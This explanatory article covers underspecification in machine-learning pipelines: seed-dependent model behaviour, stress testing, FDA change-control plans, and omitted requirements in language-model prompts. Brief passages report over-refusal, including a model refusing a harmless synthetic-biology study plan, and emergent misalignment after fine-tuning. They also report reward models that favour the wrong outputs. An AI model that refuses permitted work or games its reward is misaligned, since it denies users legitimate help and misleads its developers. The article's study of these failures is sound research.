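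The trials must also be cases the requirement applies to. If one patient in 1,000 has a particular eye disease, the clinic would have to screen about 300,000 people to find 300 with it, and even if the model made no errors on those 300, its error rate could still be 1%. Testing alone therefore can't provide much confidence that the model meets a requirement such as "never reassure a patient with this disease", however clearly the contract states it.

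### Retraining and re-approval

Vendors retrain their models to add new data or support new equipment. Suppose the clinic has approved a copy that meets the camera requirement, and the vendor then replaces it with a retrained one. If the pipeline's success rate is still 60%, that is the replacement's chance of meeting the requirement. The chance that three replacements in a row all meet it is 0.6³, or about 22%.

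The effect of changing the seed can be hard to notice. D'Amour and colleagues compared the calibration of two of their retinal models, meaning how well the predicted risks matched the actual frequency of disease. Calibration was nearly identical on each of the four camera types in the training data but clearly different on the fifth type. The researchers also altered the time of day and the laboratory tests in hospital records, then ran two kidney-injury models that differed only in the seed on the altered records. Many of the models' decisions changed, mostly at different points in the records for each model. A hospital that knew where one model was unreliable would still have to find out where the other was.

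The National Academies committee concludes that developers have to test a retrained model in both the old conditions and the new ones. It also finds that the Air Force's usual sequence of developmental and then operational tests fails for AI because these systems need repeated retraining.

Regulators face the same difficulty with medical devices. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new FDA authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Getting one for every retrained model would be slow, so the FDA allows manufacturers to get a plan for future changes authorised along with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains that the plan should describe the intended changes, set out how the manufacturer will retrain and test the model for each one, and assess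 the benefits and risks. The 2025 version keeps these three parts.

The FDA authorises the plan's test procedure in advance, and each modified version has to pass it. The manufacturer fixes the acceptance criteria beforehand and compares the new version with both the original device and the last modified version. Comparison with the original guards against gradual decline. If each update were compared only with its predecessor and could lose one percentage point of sensitivity, five updates could lose five points without failing a test. A version that fails stays off the market, although the manufacturer may repeat the test if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan.

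One hypothetical example in the guidance resembles the clinic's purchase. A manufacturer has validated software for analysing skin lesions with one camera and wants it to work on phones and tablets too. Its plan specifies the minimum properties of the new devices' cameras and the performance the software must achieve. The manufacturer tests two phones that meet the specification and finds performance statistically equivalent to the original, so it can release the update without a new submission. A heat-sensing camera isn't in the plan, so using one would require a new submission.

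In this example, the performance test protects patients better than the camera specification, because a specification might cover resolution while copies of the model differ in how they respond to colour. The guidance also sets a stricter standard than an ordinary held-out test, since the test data should generally come from several sites that did not supply the training data.

Companies have begun to use these plans. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* describes one that the FDA authorised for the Apple Watch feature that detects irregular heart rhythms. The plan specifies which changes to the algorithms are permitted and how to test that a changed version is equivalent to the authorised one. But if retraining changes a behaviour that none of the tests measure, the new version can pass and still violate a requirement.

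### How selection wears out a test

A vendor can also use a stress test to choose a model, but the test score is then weaker evidence of how well that model works. Suppose all 100 copies find 88% of diseased eyes on the clinic's camera, so none meets the requirement. The vendor runs them all on the clinic's 200 photographs and delivers the one with the best score. If the copies make their mistakes independently, the best will detect about 187, or 94%, through luck alone. Copies of one model tend to make many of the same mistakes, so the overestimate would be smaller in practice, but the best score would still tend to exceed 88%.

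Repeatedly revising one model has a similar effect. For the FDA's *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices*, researchers modified and retrained several kinds of model in rounds and tested each version on the same small dataset. The measured AUROC rose well above the true value for the population the data came from. A method called Thresholdout, which limits how much developers can learn from the test data, reduced this bias but made the estimates less certain.

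The simplest protection is for the clinic to keep a second set of photographs that the vendor never sees. The vendor chooses a model with the first set, and the clinic uses the second to decide whether to accept it. This doubles the labelling, and if the vendor fails and tries again, the second set also starts to become less reliable as a test. In its guidance on change control plans, the FDA similarly recommends keeping test data away from developers, and asks manufacturers who intend to reuse the data how they will prevent bias.

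D'Amour and colleagues suggest putting more effort into methods for building stress tests than into standard sets of tests that everybody uses. A new test for each application also stays useful longer, because developers have had fewer chances to adapt their models to it.

### Building requirements into training

If engineers can express a requirement mathematically, they may be able to design a model that cannot break it. For the diabetes predictions, a model could estimate hₖ, the chance that somebody who hasn't yet developed diabetes will develop it in year k. The risk over n years is then

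risk(n) = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

Each factor lies between 0 and 1, so adding a year can never increase the product, and the predicted risk can never fall. Every seed would produce a model that obeys the rule, so nobody would have to test for violations.

For the driving videos, Giunchiglia and colleagues used the logical rules to build models that were guaranteed to comply and also performed better. Another approach is to add a penalty for violations to the loss function. This is easier to apply to some kinds of rule, but the model may still break the rule in some situations.

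Constraints need not make a model less accurate. If F* already contains a predictor that meets the requirement, the constraint only has to make the pipeline select it. D'Amour and colleagues report, as a preliminary result, that one of their kidney-injury models performed just as well on the held-out test after they removed the time of day from its data. In a structural mismatch, by contrast, a constraint would lower the held-out score.

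The approach fails when nobody can write the requirement as a rule about inputs and outputs. It is easy to write a rule against labeling a traffic light both red and green, but a model can obey that rule and still call a red light green. Nobody can write "find 90% of diseased eyes on the clinic's camera" as a formula, so the vendor has to rely on photographs.

### Training several candidates

The vendor could train many models and use stress tests to choose one, instead of delivering the first that passes the held-out test. If 8% of copies meet all five requirements, it would need to train about 13 on average to get one that does. With 30 copies, the chance of having at least one is about 91%. The vendor must also be able to identify it, which requires good tests of all five requirements and fresh data for the final check. If a requirement has no test data, training more candidates doesn't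 help the vendor choose a model that meets it.

Averaging the candidates' answers avoids the choice and often improves held-out accuracy. But D'Amour and colleagues warn that an average isn't guaranteed to do better on a stress test than one carefully chosen predictor, because it includes bad predictors. In the dust example, averaging the program that ignored dust with the one that counted it gives a worse answer than the good program alone.

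### Checking for disagreement

Candidates can also be useful without labels. Suppose two models classify each photograph as diseased or healthy. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. If e₁ and e₂ are their error rates, d is the share of photographs on which they disagree and b is the share on which both are wrong, then

(e₁ + e₂)/2 = d/2 + b

If two copies disagree on 12% of the clinic's photographs, their average error rate is at least 6%. If the contract's maximum error rate is below 6%, at least one copy breaches it.

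Disagreement tends to rise under a deployment shift. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary ImageNet pictures and 50.9% of ObjectNet pictures of the same kinds of object. For the larger BiT network, the figures were 9.4% and 25.3%. A clinic that saw a similar jump on its own photographs would have good reason to investigate.

Agreement is much weaker evidence, because b could be large. With more than two possible answers, disagreement still means that at least one model is wrong, so the ResNet-50 copies' disagreement on ObjectNet implied an average error rate of at least 25%, but the actual rate was 74%. The check is therefore better for detecting problems than for justifying acceptance.

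### Monitoring after acceptance

Some faults will appear only in use. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers how they will monitor a modified device and whether they have a plan for returning to an earlier version. According to the National Academies committee, some developers of self-driving cars selectively record data when the AI and the human driver disagree, which focuses attention on the situations most likely to reveal a fault.

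Monitoring could replace some acceptance testing. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about such a device before it goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. This would make sense where premarket tests can't cover all the ways people will use a device, provided that somebody finds out when the device makes a mistake.

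An eye clinic might not notice if its screening model had 80% sensitivity instead of 93%. Suppose it screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have retinopathy. The model would refer 80 of them instead of 93. The specialist sees only the people who were referred, and the number of sick people varies between groups of 1,000, so 80 confirmed cases would not look suspicious. The 20 people the model missed would go home reassured and may not return until their sight gets worse.

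To detect the problem sooner, the clinic has to check some of the patients the model cleared. If the model clears 780 of the 900 healthy people, about 2.5% of all the patients it clears will have retinopathy when its sensitivity is 80%, against 0.9% when it is 93%. A specialist who re-examined 400 randomly chosen photographs of cleared patients would expect to find about ten missed cases with the worse model and about four with the better one. This check takes twice as many photographs as the stress test and gives weaker evidence, because most of the 400 show healthy eyes. The clinic would do better to run the stress test before it accepts each version, and to use monitoring for conditions it couldn't test in advance.

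## What happens to the distinction in large language models?

Suppose the clinic also uses a general-purpose language model to write to patients about their results. Nobody trained this model for the clinic. A manager writes a prompt asking for a short, friendly letter in plain English, and the model produces one for each patient.

The prompt now serves much the same purpose as the contract did for the screening model. It is the only statement of the task that the model receives, and it leaves a lot out. For example, it has no instruction to tell patients what to do if their sight suddenly gets worse. The letters may include this advice anyway, because training has made it a default. If so, the clinic is relying on a behaviour that it never asked for and may never have noticed.

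The clinic also can't compare the model with others trained the same way. The vendor of the screening model could train it ten times with different random seeds and see how the results differed, but a customer of a language model gets only the one the developer released. If the letters leave out the advice, the clinic can see that its prompt didn't ask for it, but can't tell whether a different seed would have produced a model that included it.

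### Sixty requirements for three tasks

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined how often defaults fill such gaps in three tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and writing product descriptions. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each task. They took some from prompts that developers had put online and used GPT-4o to generate others, by having it list ways an application could fail and examine the mistakes of smaller models. Three people then chose the requirements they considered important.

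Each prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements. The researchers cycled through the list, so one prompt contained requirements 1 to 10, the next 2 to 11, and so on. Each requirement therefore appeared in half of the prompts.

Each requirement also had its own validator to check whether an output met it. The model o3-mini drafted each validator as either a short program or a step-by-step plan, and GPT-4.1 mini applied the plans to the outputs. People who checked a sample of these judgements agreed with 95.6% of them.

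The main experiment used Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini. Omitting a requirement reduced the share of outputs that met it by 22.6 percentage points on average, and by 93.1 points in the worst case. But in 41.1% of cases, a model met an omitted requirement in at least 98% of its outputs.

Models met omitted requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, much more reliably than conditional ones, such as warning travellers about the weather. They reached the 98% standard in 70.7% of cases for format requirements but in only 22.9% for conditional ones. Format conventions apply to many tasks, so developers have probably trained models to follow them, whereas conditional requirements often concern unusual situations.

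The defaults also varied more than the stated behaviour. When a requirement was omitted, the share of outputs that met it had a standard deviation of 8.9 points across prompts, more than twice the figure for stated requirements. Editing one line of a prompt may therefore change a behaviour that the line doesn't mention.

Updating the model had a similar effect. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. After an update, scores fell by more than 20 points on 5.9% of omitted requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. When the prompt didn't ask for output that was easy to skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce it than the May version. The conference version, *What Prompts Don’t Say* (2026), also reports the 41.1% figure and the doubled risk.

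Even a rate of 5.9% can matter, because an application can depend on many defaults. If the clinic's letters depended on 20 of them, the clinic could expect about one to get that much worse with each update.

### How many letters would someone have to read?

Developers often find a missing requirement by reading outputs until something looks wrong. Yang and colleagues calculate how long this takes. Suppose that a requirement is relevant to a share a of the outputs, that the model violates it in a share b of those, and that the reader notices a share c of the violations. To find the gap with probability p, the reader has to inspect

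N = log(1 − p) / log(1 − a × b × c)

outputs, assuming that they are independent. If the requirement is relevant to 20% of outputs, the model violates it in half of those and the reader always notices, each output has a 10% chance of revealing the gap. The chance of missing it in N outputs is 0.9ᴺ, which first falls below 5% when N is 29.

As with the rule of three, rare cases take far more checking. If the requirement were relevant to 2% of outputs instead of 20%, the reader would have to read 299 outputs. The formula also covers only one requirement at a time. If ten independent requirements were each as easy to find as the one in the example, reading 29 outputs would reveal all ten only about 62% of the time.

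The assumption that the reader always notices a fault is optimistic. A rude sentence stands out, but a letter without advice about sudden loss of sight looks complete to anyone who hasn't thought of including it. For a requirement that nobody has in mind, c may be close to zero, and no realistic amount of reading will reveal the omission. The clinic would do better to ask an eye specialist what the letters should contain.

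### Why not state everything?

Yang and colleagues found that the obvious remedy, putting every known requirement in the prompt, lowered compliance. Outputs met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt, but with 19 requirements, average compliance fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. At 85%, a typical output violates about three of the 19.

Some requirements conflicted. For example, making a product description easy to skim can break other rules about its format. But compliance also fell sharply without any obvious conflict, as when GPT-4o's compliance with an instruction to use analogies and examples dropped by 81.3 points. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be able to follow longer lists.

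The researchers then tried to improve the 19-requirement prompts automatically, using Llama 3.3. Two existing tools gave inconsistent results, but a version of one tool raised average compliance by 5.8 points when it received a score based on all the requirements. Another method searched for the best subset of requirements to state and left the rest to the model's defaults. It raised average compliance by 3.8 points and shortened the prompts by more than 40%.

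The second method works because developers can deliberately leave a requirement out of the prompt and still judge any output by it, as long as they have written it down. Such a requirement isn't missing in the sense used so far. All 60 requirements in the study were of this kind, since the researchers had a validator for each. The clinic could likewise keep a full list of what its letters must contain, put only some of it in the prompt, and check letters against the whole list whenever the prompt or the model changes.

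### When only the user knows the answer

Defaults can supply a polite tone or a sensible layout, but not the name of the file that a user has in mind. *LHAW*, which removes information from agents' instructions, examines omissions of this kind. It runs several trials of each altered task and classifies the omission by the results. An omission is outcome-critical if every trial fails, divergent if some trials succeed but they don't all end in the same state, and benign if every trial succeeds.

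Of the 233 altered versions of tasks from a simulated software company, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 were divergent and 15 were benign. The other 18 had become different tasks that the agents could complete as written. For example, removing the age range from "find all users aged 18 to 34" leaves a clear request to find all users.

The benign share in *LHAW* is about 6%, far below the 41.1% that Yang and colleagues found, but the two figures measure different things. *LHAW* favoured details that a language model had rated as critical and hard to guess, so its figure doesn't indicate how often ordinary users' omissions matter.

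They also let agents ask a simulated user about the missing information. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts. MCP-Atlas tests the use of software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro is the set of programming tasks discussed earlier.

| Agent and tasks | Full instructions | Information removed | Information removed, questions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
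| Claude Opus 4.5, MCP-Atlas | 100 | 47 | 78 |
| GPT-5.2, MCP-Atlas | 100 | 42 | 74 |
| GPT-5.2, SWE-Bench Pro | 88 | 69 | 91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, SWE-Bench Pro | 96 | 79 | 79 |

Agents recovered much of the loss by asking questions, but how often they asked depended on the model and the prompt. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11%. On MCP-Atlas, Sonnet asked 266 questions when the prompt described the user as waiting to help and 124 when it described a busy executive. Vague wording could be more harmful than leaving the detail out, because a phrase such as "the file" often led agents to make a confident but wrong assumption.

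The divergent results all came from the same trained model, which can behave differently from one attempt to the next because language models usually choose their words partly at random. This variation can be mistaken for pipeline underspecification. To find out whether training left a behaviour open, researchers have to compare separately trained models.

### Why a new version is a poor test

Yang and colleagues' comparison of model versions comes closer. When a prompt omits a requirement, the model's behaviour depends on what its training happened to produce, so the omission can expose users to pipeline underspecification. The clinic's omission would do no harm if every model trained the same way with a different random seed would have included the advice about sudden loss of sight. But if only half would have, whether the clinic's letters included that advice would depend on the developer's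 random seed.

But a new version of GPT-4o isn't another run of the pipeline that produced the old one. The developer may have changed the data, the training method or its idea of a good answer. For example, OpenAI may have decided that answers should read less like lists, which made them harder to skim. That difference would come from changing the pipeline, so it wouldn't be evidence that either pipeline was underspecified.

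Differences in data alone can have large effects. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares two branches of a model that saw different data near the end of pretraining, the first phase in which a language model learns to predict text. Researchers then trained both branches to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The branches learned this about equally well, reaching 59.4% and 58.7% accuracy. But the tendency to refuse requests fell by 16.9 points in one branch and 6.1 in the other, although the training rewarded only correct arithmetic.

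A held-out arithmetic test would not have revealed this difference, but the data caused it. A cleaner experiment keeps the data and method the same and changes only the seed.

### Language models that differ only in the seed

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released 45 new training runs of small language models, bringing the total to ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed determined a model's starting values and how the training text was divided into batches. Models of the same size generally had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests. The two exceptions were runs of the largest model in which training had become unstable, and a tester would have noticed their unusual scores.

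The models agreed less about individual questions. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa ended at about 0.5 on two science tests. If each of four answers is equally popular, two models with that kappa give the same answer to about 62% of the questions. This disagreement is predictive multiplicity, and it doesn't show how the models would behave after a shift.

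Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, tested that directly. They trained 278 small networks on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The statements identified each city by a code and never gave its coordinates, so the networks could learn the map only from the relations between cities. The networks differed only in their seed, and their final losses were all within 5% of each other.

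The researchers then fine-tuned every network on a new task, calculating the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each training question, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. On new questions of this kind, the median network scored 0.89. On questions that mixed the two regions, scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, and only 15 of the 278 networks reached 0.30.

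Choosing a network by its pretraining loss would hardly have helped. Two of the 27 networks with the lowest loss were among the 15 successful ones, about as many as chance would produce. Scores on the familiar questions were more informative. They had a correlation of 0.51 with scores on the mixed questions, though many networks did well on the familiar questions but badly on the mixed ones. Because the familiar scores varied too, the 278 networks don't all belong to one near-equivalent set. Still, networks with similar familiar scores differed greatly on the mixed questions, as expected under pipeline underspecification.

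Yang and Park traced the difference to each network's internal map of the cities. When they trained two poor networks to match a good one's internal activity, their scores on mixed questions rose to 0.28 and 0.27. Training them to match the good network's outputs on the pretraining text left their scores at about 0.07. Two models can thus respond almost identically to ordinary text and still learn different things from the same fine-tuning. A company that fine-tunes a language model cannot detect this difference by comparing outputs beforehand.

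The differences were smaller in real language models. Yang and Park fine-tuned the ten-seed Pythia models on invented facts about people, cities and countries, then asked questions that required combining two facts. Scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 for models with 160 million parameters and from 0.30 to 0.54 for those with 410 million. Commercial models are far larger, and Yang and Park say it is unknown whether the effect persists at that scale.

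### Changing the seed only in later training

Most developers who adapt a language model start from somebody else's pretrained version, so they control only the fine-tuning seed. Changing it can also move ordinary test scores. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a variance of 18.22 across five seeds on one language task, a standard deviation of about 4.3 percentage points. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), runs differed by about twice the sampling error of a 1,000-question test. These results are a reason not to compare two training methods using one run each. They are weaker evidence of pipeline underspecification, because a held-out test could distinguish many of the models.

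Safety can also vary with the fine-tuning seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports on models fine-tuned five times on the same data. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. But fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, so a developer couldn't have avoided the problem by choosing a different seed.

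The evidence is similarly mixed for emergent misalignment, the tendency of some models to behave badly across many subjects after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found it consistently across seeds in only 2 of 12 open models. By contrast, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule for a model trained on risky financial advice to look for a well-behaved alternative. They found no run that had learned the advice equally well and was clearly better aligned. For that model and dataset, the problem looks more like a structural mismatch.

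Rewarding a behaviour directly might make it less dependent on the seed. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports a measure of how far a model's actions depend on its reasoning. When training rewarded only accuracy, the measure was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 across three seeds. When training also rewarded faithful reasoning, it was +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The narrower spread would fit the idea that adding a criterion shrinks the set of near-equivalent models, but three runs per objective are too few to establish it. *Why2Speak* also cautions that results varied more between runs than between the two objectives.

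### Reward models that agree in training and diverge in use

Chatbots get many of their defaults from a reward model, a network that scores answers. Developers train it on pairs of answers that people have compared, then use its scores to train the chatbot. The usual method assumes that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where r is the score. Only the difference between the scores matters, so a reward model that gives two answers 1 and 3 makes the same prediction as one that gives them 6 and 8. This is harmless when one model ranks answers to one question, but it causes trouble when developers combine scores from several models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, therefore added a small penalty that kept the scores near zero.

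Their team, which included D'Amour and Heller, wanted to know whether the training data also left more important things undetermined. For each of three tasks at each of three model sizes, they trained 25 reward models, using five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds per pretraining seed. Held-out accuracy hardly varied across seeds. The largest models averaged 71.4% on summaries and 69.2% on helpful replies, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 points.

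The researchers then had the reward models choose the best of 16 outputs for the same prompt. Two models with different pretraining seeds chose different outputs more than half the time on both tasks. Some of those choices may have been between equally good answers, so the scores are more informative. Models with a different pretraining seed rated the chosen output significantly lower than the model that had chosen it did.

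Part of that gap is a selection effect, because the output a reward model scores highest will tend to be one it overrates. But reward models that shared a pretraining seed with the model used to select the output also scored it higher than those that didn't. Selection alone wouldn't produce that pattern, so the pretraining seed must have affected which mistakes the reward models made.

The disagreement grew when the researchers used one reward model to train a language model, because training moved the outputs away from the ones people had compared. The developer causes this deployment shift by using the reward model as intended.

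Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, also found that ten reward models trained on the same data gave the same answer different scores. This is weaker evidence because the ten models shared one frozen network and differed only in a briefly trained final layer. More training might have brought their scores closer together.

Combining several reward models helped in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, especially when the models had different pretraining seeds, but it couldn't remove errors that all the models shared. Language models trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic layouts. In these cases, every available reward model gave higher scores to the wrong behaviour.

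### Was the rule missing, or did the model not learn it?

Some developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave, including when a user's prompt gives no guidance. The clinic could check such a document to see which defaults the developer intended. If a model behaves badly, either the document didn't cover the situation properly or the model failed to learn what the document required.

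In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for both kinds of failure. They generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values, such as following instructions and giving sound business advice. Twelve models answered each request. Another model rated from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured each value, and the researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the ratings.

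Three language models also judged, by majority vote, whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the company's published behaviour document, the Model Spec. They flagged all five answers as non-compliant or ambiguous for 1.1% of a random sample of the requests, and for 5.1% of the requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly.

The researchers argue that these cases point to faults in the document. If five very different answers all fail, there may be no answer that satisfies every rule. But difficult requests could also cause both the disagreement and the failures, so the researchers read individual cases to see what had gone wrong. Four of their examples show how the diagnosis can differ.

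| Request | What the document contains | What happened | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information with both research and harmful uses | A rule to assume good intentions, and safety rules that favour refusal | Helping broke one rule and refusing broke another | Two requirements conflict |
| Instructions for making self-defence tools | No rule ranking a bare refusal below one with safe alternatives | All five refused to explain how to make firearms, but only some offered alternatives | A requirement is missing |
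| A home science course without evolution or climate change | A rule about factual accuracy, with no ruling on omissions | Judges disagreed about whether a course that left them out was acceptable | A requirement is imprecise |
| An essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good | A rule to present any viewpoint, and a similar example about a tobacco company | All five models refused | The models did not learn the rule, or gave factual accuracy priority |

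The vaccine case is the clearest candidate for a failure of learning, although Zhang, Sleight and colleagues also see a tension between the document's principles. The random seed is unlikely to explain it, because all five models behaved the same way.

Judging by the totals, failures of learning may be more common than faults in the document. When OpenAI's models strongly disagreed on a request, all five answers passed 17.9% of the time and none passed 5.1% of the time. In the remaining 77% of cases, at least one passed and at least one did not. If the judges were right, a compliant answer was possible in each of those cases, and at least one model failed to give it.

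The judges are a weak point in that argument because they had to interpret the same imprecise document. One flagged 48.1% of answers and the other two about 36%, and agreement among the three was only moderate (kappa = 0.42). For the requests with the most disagreement, all five models failed on 9.7% by majority vote, but on 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough to fail an answer. Better wording might therefore change the apparent failure rate even if the models stayed the same.

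The five models had the same behaviour document but differed in size and training, so comparing them isn't a seed experiment either, and their disagreements can't show how much one pipeline leaves undetermined. A difference between two released products may also have nothing to do with what either model learned. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 answered a harmless request for a study plan in synthetic biology, but Claude Opus 4 refused it. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues attribute such refusals mainly to a separate safety filter that Anthropic had added to Opus.

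## Where have writers run the two meanings together, and why?

When a writer calls a system "underspecified", readers often have to work out which problem the writer means. Some passages are merely worded loosely, and their point holds under either meaning. In others, the writer deliberately connects the two problems and explains how one leads to the other. A passage is mistaken only if it uses evidence about one problem to support a conclusion about the other. Loose wording seems to be far more common than that mistake.

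### A paper that invites both readings

D'Amour and colleagues (2020) defined underspecification as a property of a pipeline, and their definition doesn't mention requirements. It would apply even to a pipeline whose predictors nobody planned to use.

The paper still mentions requirements often. D'Amour and colleagues use the word "contract" for the claim supported by a held-out score, although this claim is a statistical guarantee about average performance, not a record of what anybody asked for. Datanami's *Googlers Speak Out on the Scourge of ML Underspecification* (2020), a trade-press article, quotes their advice to build stress tests that "crisply represent requirements". D'Amour and colleagues also write that developers resolve underspecification by "specifying additional criteria". A machine-learning engineer will take this to mean that the pipeline should select predictors by those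 criteria, but a requirements engineer could take it to mean adding lines to a document, which would leave the pipeline unchanged.

The paper's argument doesn't depend on this ambiguity, because its evidence comes from comparing retrained models. It uses requirements only to explain why the differences between those models matter.

A year later, D'Amour and Heller defined underspecification more broadly on Google's research blog, as the "gap between the requirements that practitioners often have in mind" and those "actually enforced by the ML pipeline". The clinic had its own camera in mind when it signed the first contract, but the vendor's pipeline didn't enforce good performance on that camera. On the new definition this is underspecification, whether or not the contract mentioned the camera.

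Taken literally, the new definition also includes cases where every predictor fails. If the vendor's specialists had counted specks of dust as bleeds, every successful training run would have returned a program that did the same. The pipeline would have enforced a different requirement from the one the clinic had in mind. Yet the 2020 paper treats this kind of structural mismatch as a separate failure, and the blog post lists it among the well-known causes of failure that are distinct from underspecification.

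The definition also leaves out some missing requirements. Nobody at the clinic had thought about unreadable photographs, so nobody had a requirement in mind for the pipeline to enforce. Under D'Amour and Heller's wording, the gap exists only once somebody notices the omission.

Their redefinition still links the two meanings deliberately rather than confusing them. They explain that a pipeline may be able to return a model that meets every requirement, but nothing guarantees that the model it returns will meet any requirement beyond accuracy on held-out data. Their experiments measure the original property by changing only the random seed. They conclude that the problem calls for "full specification and testing of requirements". The words "and testing" are essential, because a reader who remembers only "full specification" will expect better written requirements to fix the model.

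The broad definition did not displace the narrow one, to which D'Amour and colleagues returned in the journal version of 2022.

### What summaries kept and lost

FinRegLab is a non-profit that studies new technology in financial services. Its summary of D'Amour and colleagues describes underspecification as a statistical phenomenon in which "an observed issue may have several possible causes", not all of them "accounted for in the model".

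The second half of that description is wrong, because neither model had left out a cause. The epidemic model included both the rate of infection and the length of time people stay infectious, and the program that counted bleeds measured both blood-coloured spots and dark spots. The data couldn't determine how much weight each quantity should get.

FinRegLab then reports that the researchers call for "greater rigor in specifying model requirements" and for stress tests before anyone approves a model. This is a fair account of their advice, but the advice doesn't follow from FinRegLab's definition, which gets the reason for it wrong. If the fault were a cause missing from the model, the obvious remedy would be to add that cause.

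Journalists mostly kept to the pipeline meaning. In the MIT Technology Review article *The way we train AI is fundamentally flawed*, Heaven (2020) located the fault in training and contrasted underspecification with the more familiar problem of a mismatch between training data and the data a model is used on.

Datanami quoted the pipeline definition accurately, but then paraphrased it as a model that has several reasonable explanations for its data. A trained model has only one way of producing its answers, though the same pipeline could have produced models that work differently. The paraphrase is just loosely worded, but it could mislead a buyer who hoped to find underspecification by inspecting the delivered model, because the alternatives are in models the vendor didn't ship.

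CLN Stat's *How Underspecification Undermines Artificial Intelligence*, written for medical laboratory managers, quotes the pathology researcher He Sarina Yang on two root causes of underspecification. A model may be so complicated that its starting values affect the result, and the test data may not represent all the conditions in which the model will be used. Neither cause is a missing requirement. The article adds that laboratories typically use simpler models, such as random forests, which are less vulnerable. Simple models can still be underspecified, however. The epidemic model had only two unknown numbers, yet it allowed two very different forecasts.

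### How software engineers borrowed the term

The two meanings are closest in work on prompts. Yang and colleagues define underspecification as "the omission of essential requirements in a prompt", so that "multiple valid but inconsistent behaviors" remain possible. The first part describes missing requirements, while the second resembles the 2020 definition, because many outputs can satisfy the same prompt much as many predictors can have the same held-out score.

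Yang and colleagues describe underspecification as a known challenge in both conventional software and machine-learning pipelines, citing D'Amour and colleagues for the pipelines. They then argue that prompting amplifies it, and compare the three kinds of system in a table. One row lists the consequences as inconsistent and unexpected behaviour for prompts, biases and failures to generalise for machine-learning models, and products that don't meet customers' needs for conventional software. The row remains in the latest version of the paper.

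Yang and colleagues argue that underspecification is more of a problem for prompts than for trained models, because developers write prompts by trial and error and because prompts and models change quickly, often with little record of what changed. These are good reasons to expect prompt writers to overlook more requirements than conventional software teams do, but they have no bearing on how many near-equivalent predictors the pipeline for an image classifier can return. To show that prompts have more of a problem, Yang and colleagues would need to measure the same problem in both prompts and trained models.

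Yang and colleagues don't support their claim that prompts are "more prone to underspecification" than trained models. The same table lists training data, architecture and pipeline as the means by which developers specify a machine-learning model, so they could argue that whatever the data leave open is an omission from the specification, just as a missing line is an omission from a prompt. But they don't make this argument or explain how to compare the two kinds of omission. Their experiments don't depend on the claim, because the experiments compare stated requirements with omitted ones in prompts alone.

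A reader could easily see confusion in *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning*, a requirements-engineering paper by Heyn, Mao and colleagues (2025), though there is little. They observe that engineers struggle to turn general requirements into requirements for data. The resulting underspecification, they write, lets implementation choices vary and brings "a lack of robustness against context changes". The first effect is typical of missing requirements, because two programmers can build different things from the same vague document. The second, failure in a new context, is the subject of the 2020 paper.

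That sentence, however, cites a 2018 paper on product lines (families of related software products) and how to find the points in their requirements where the products may differ. Heyn and colleagues cite D'Amour and colleagues three sentences later, for the point that a model that relies on correlations may fail in a new setting. Anyone who looked for confusion by collecting papers that use the word and cite D'Amour would wrongly include this one.

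An example from Heyn and colleagues shows that the link they draw is also real. Siemens supplied a prototype device that attaches to an electric motor and should raise an alarm when the cooling system fails. A broken fan blade can reduce airflow and also makes the motor vibrate. If every vibrating motor in the training data had a cooling fault, a model could rely on vibration alone and do well on a held-out test. But some mechanical faults make a motor vibrate without affecting its cooling.

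In three workshops, two Siemens engineers and two researchers drew a diagram of these causes and derived requirements from it. One requirement is that the training data include mechanical faults that cause vibration without causing a cooling fault. Another is that the model must not detect cooling faults from vibration alone.

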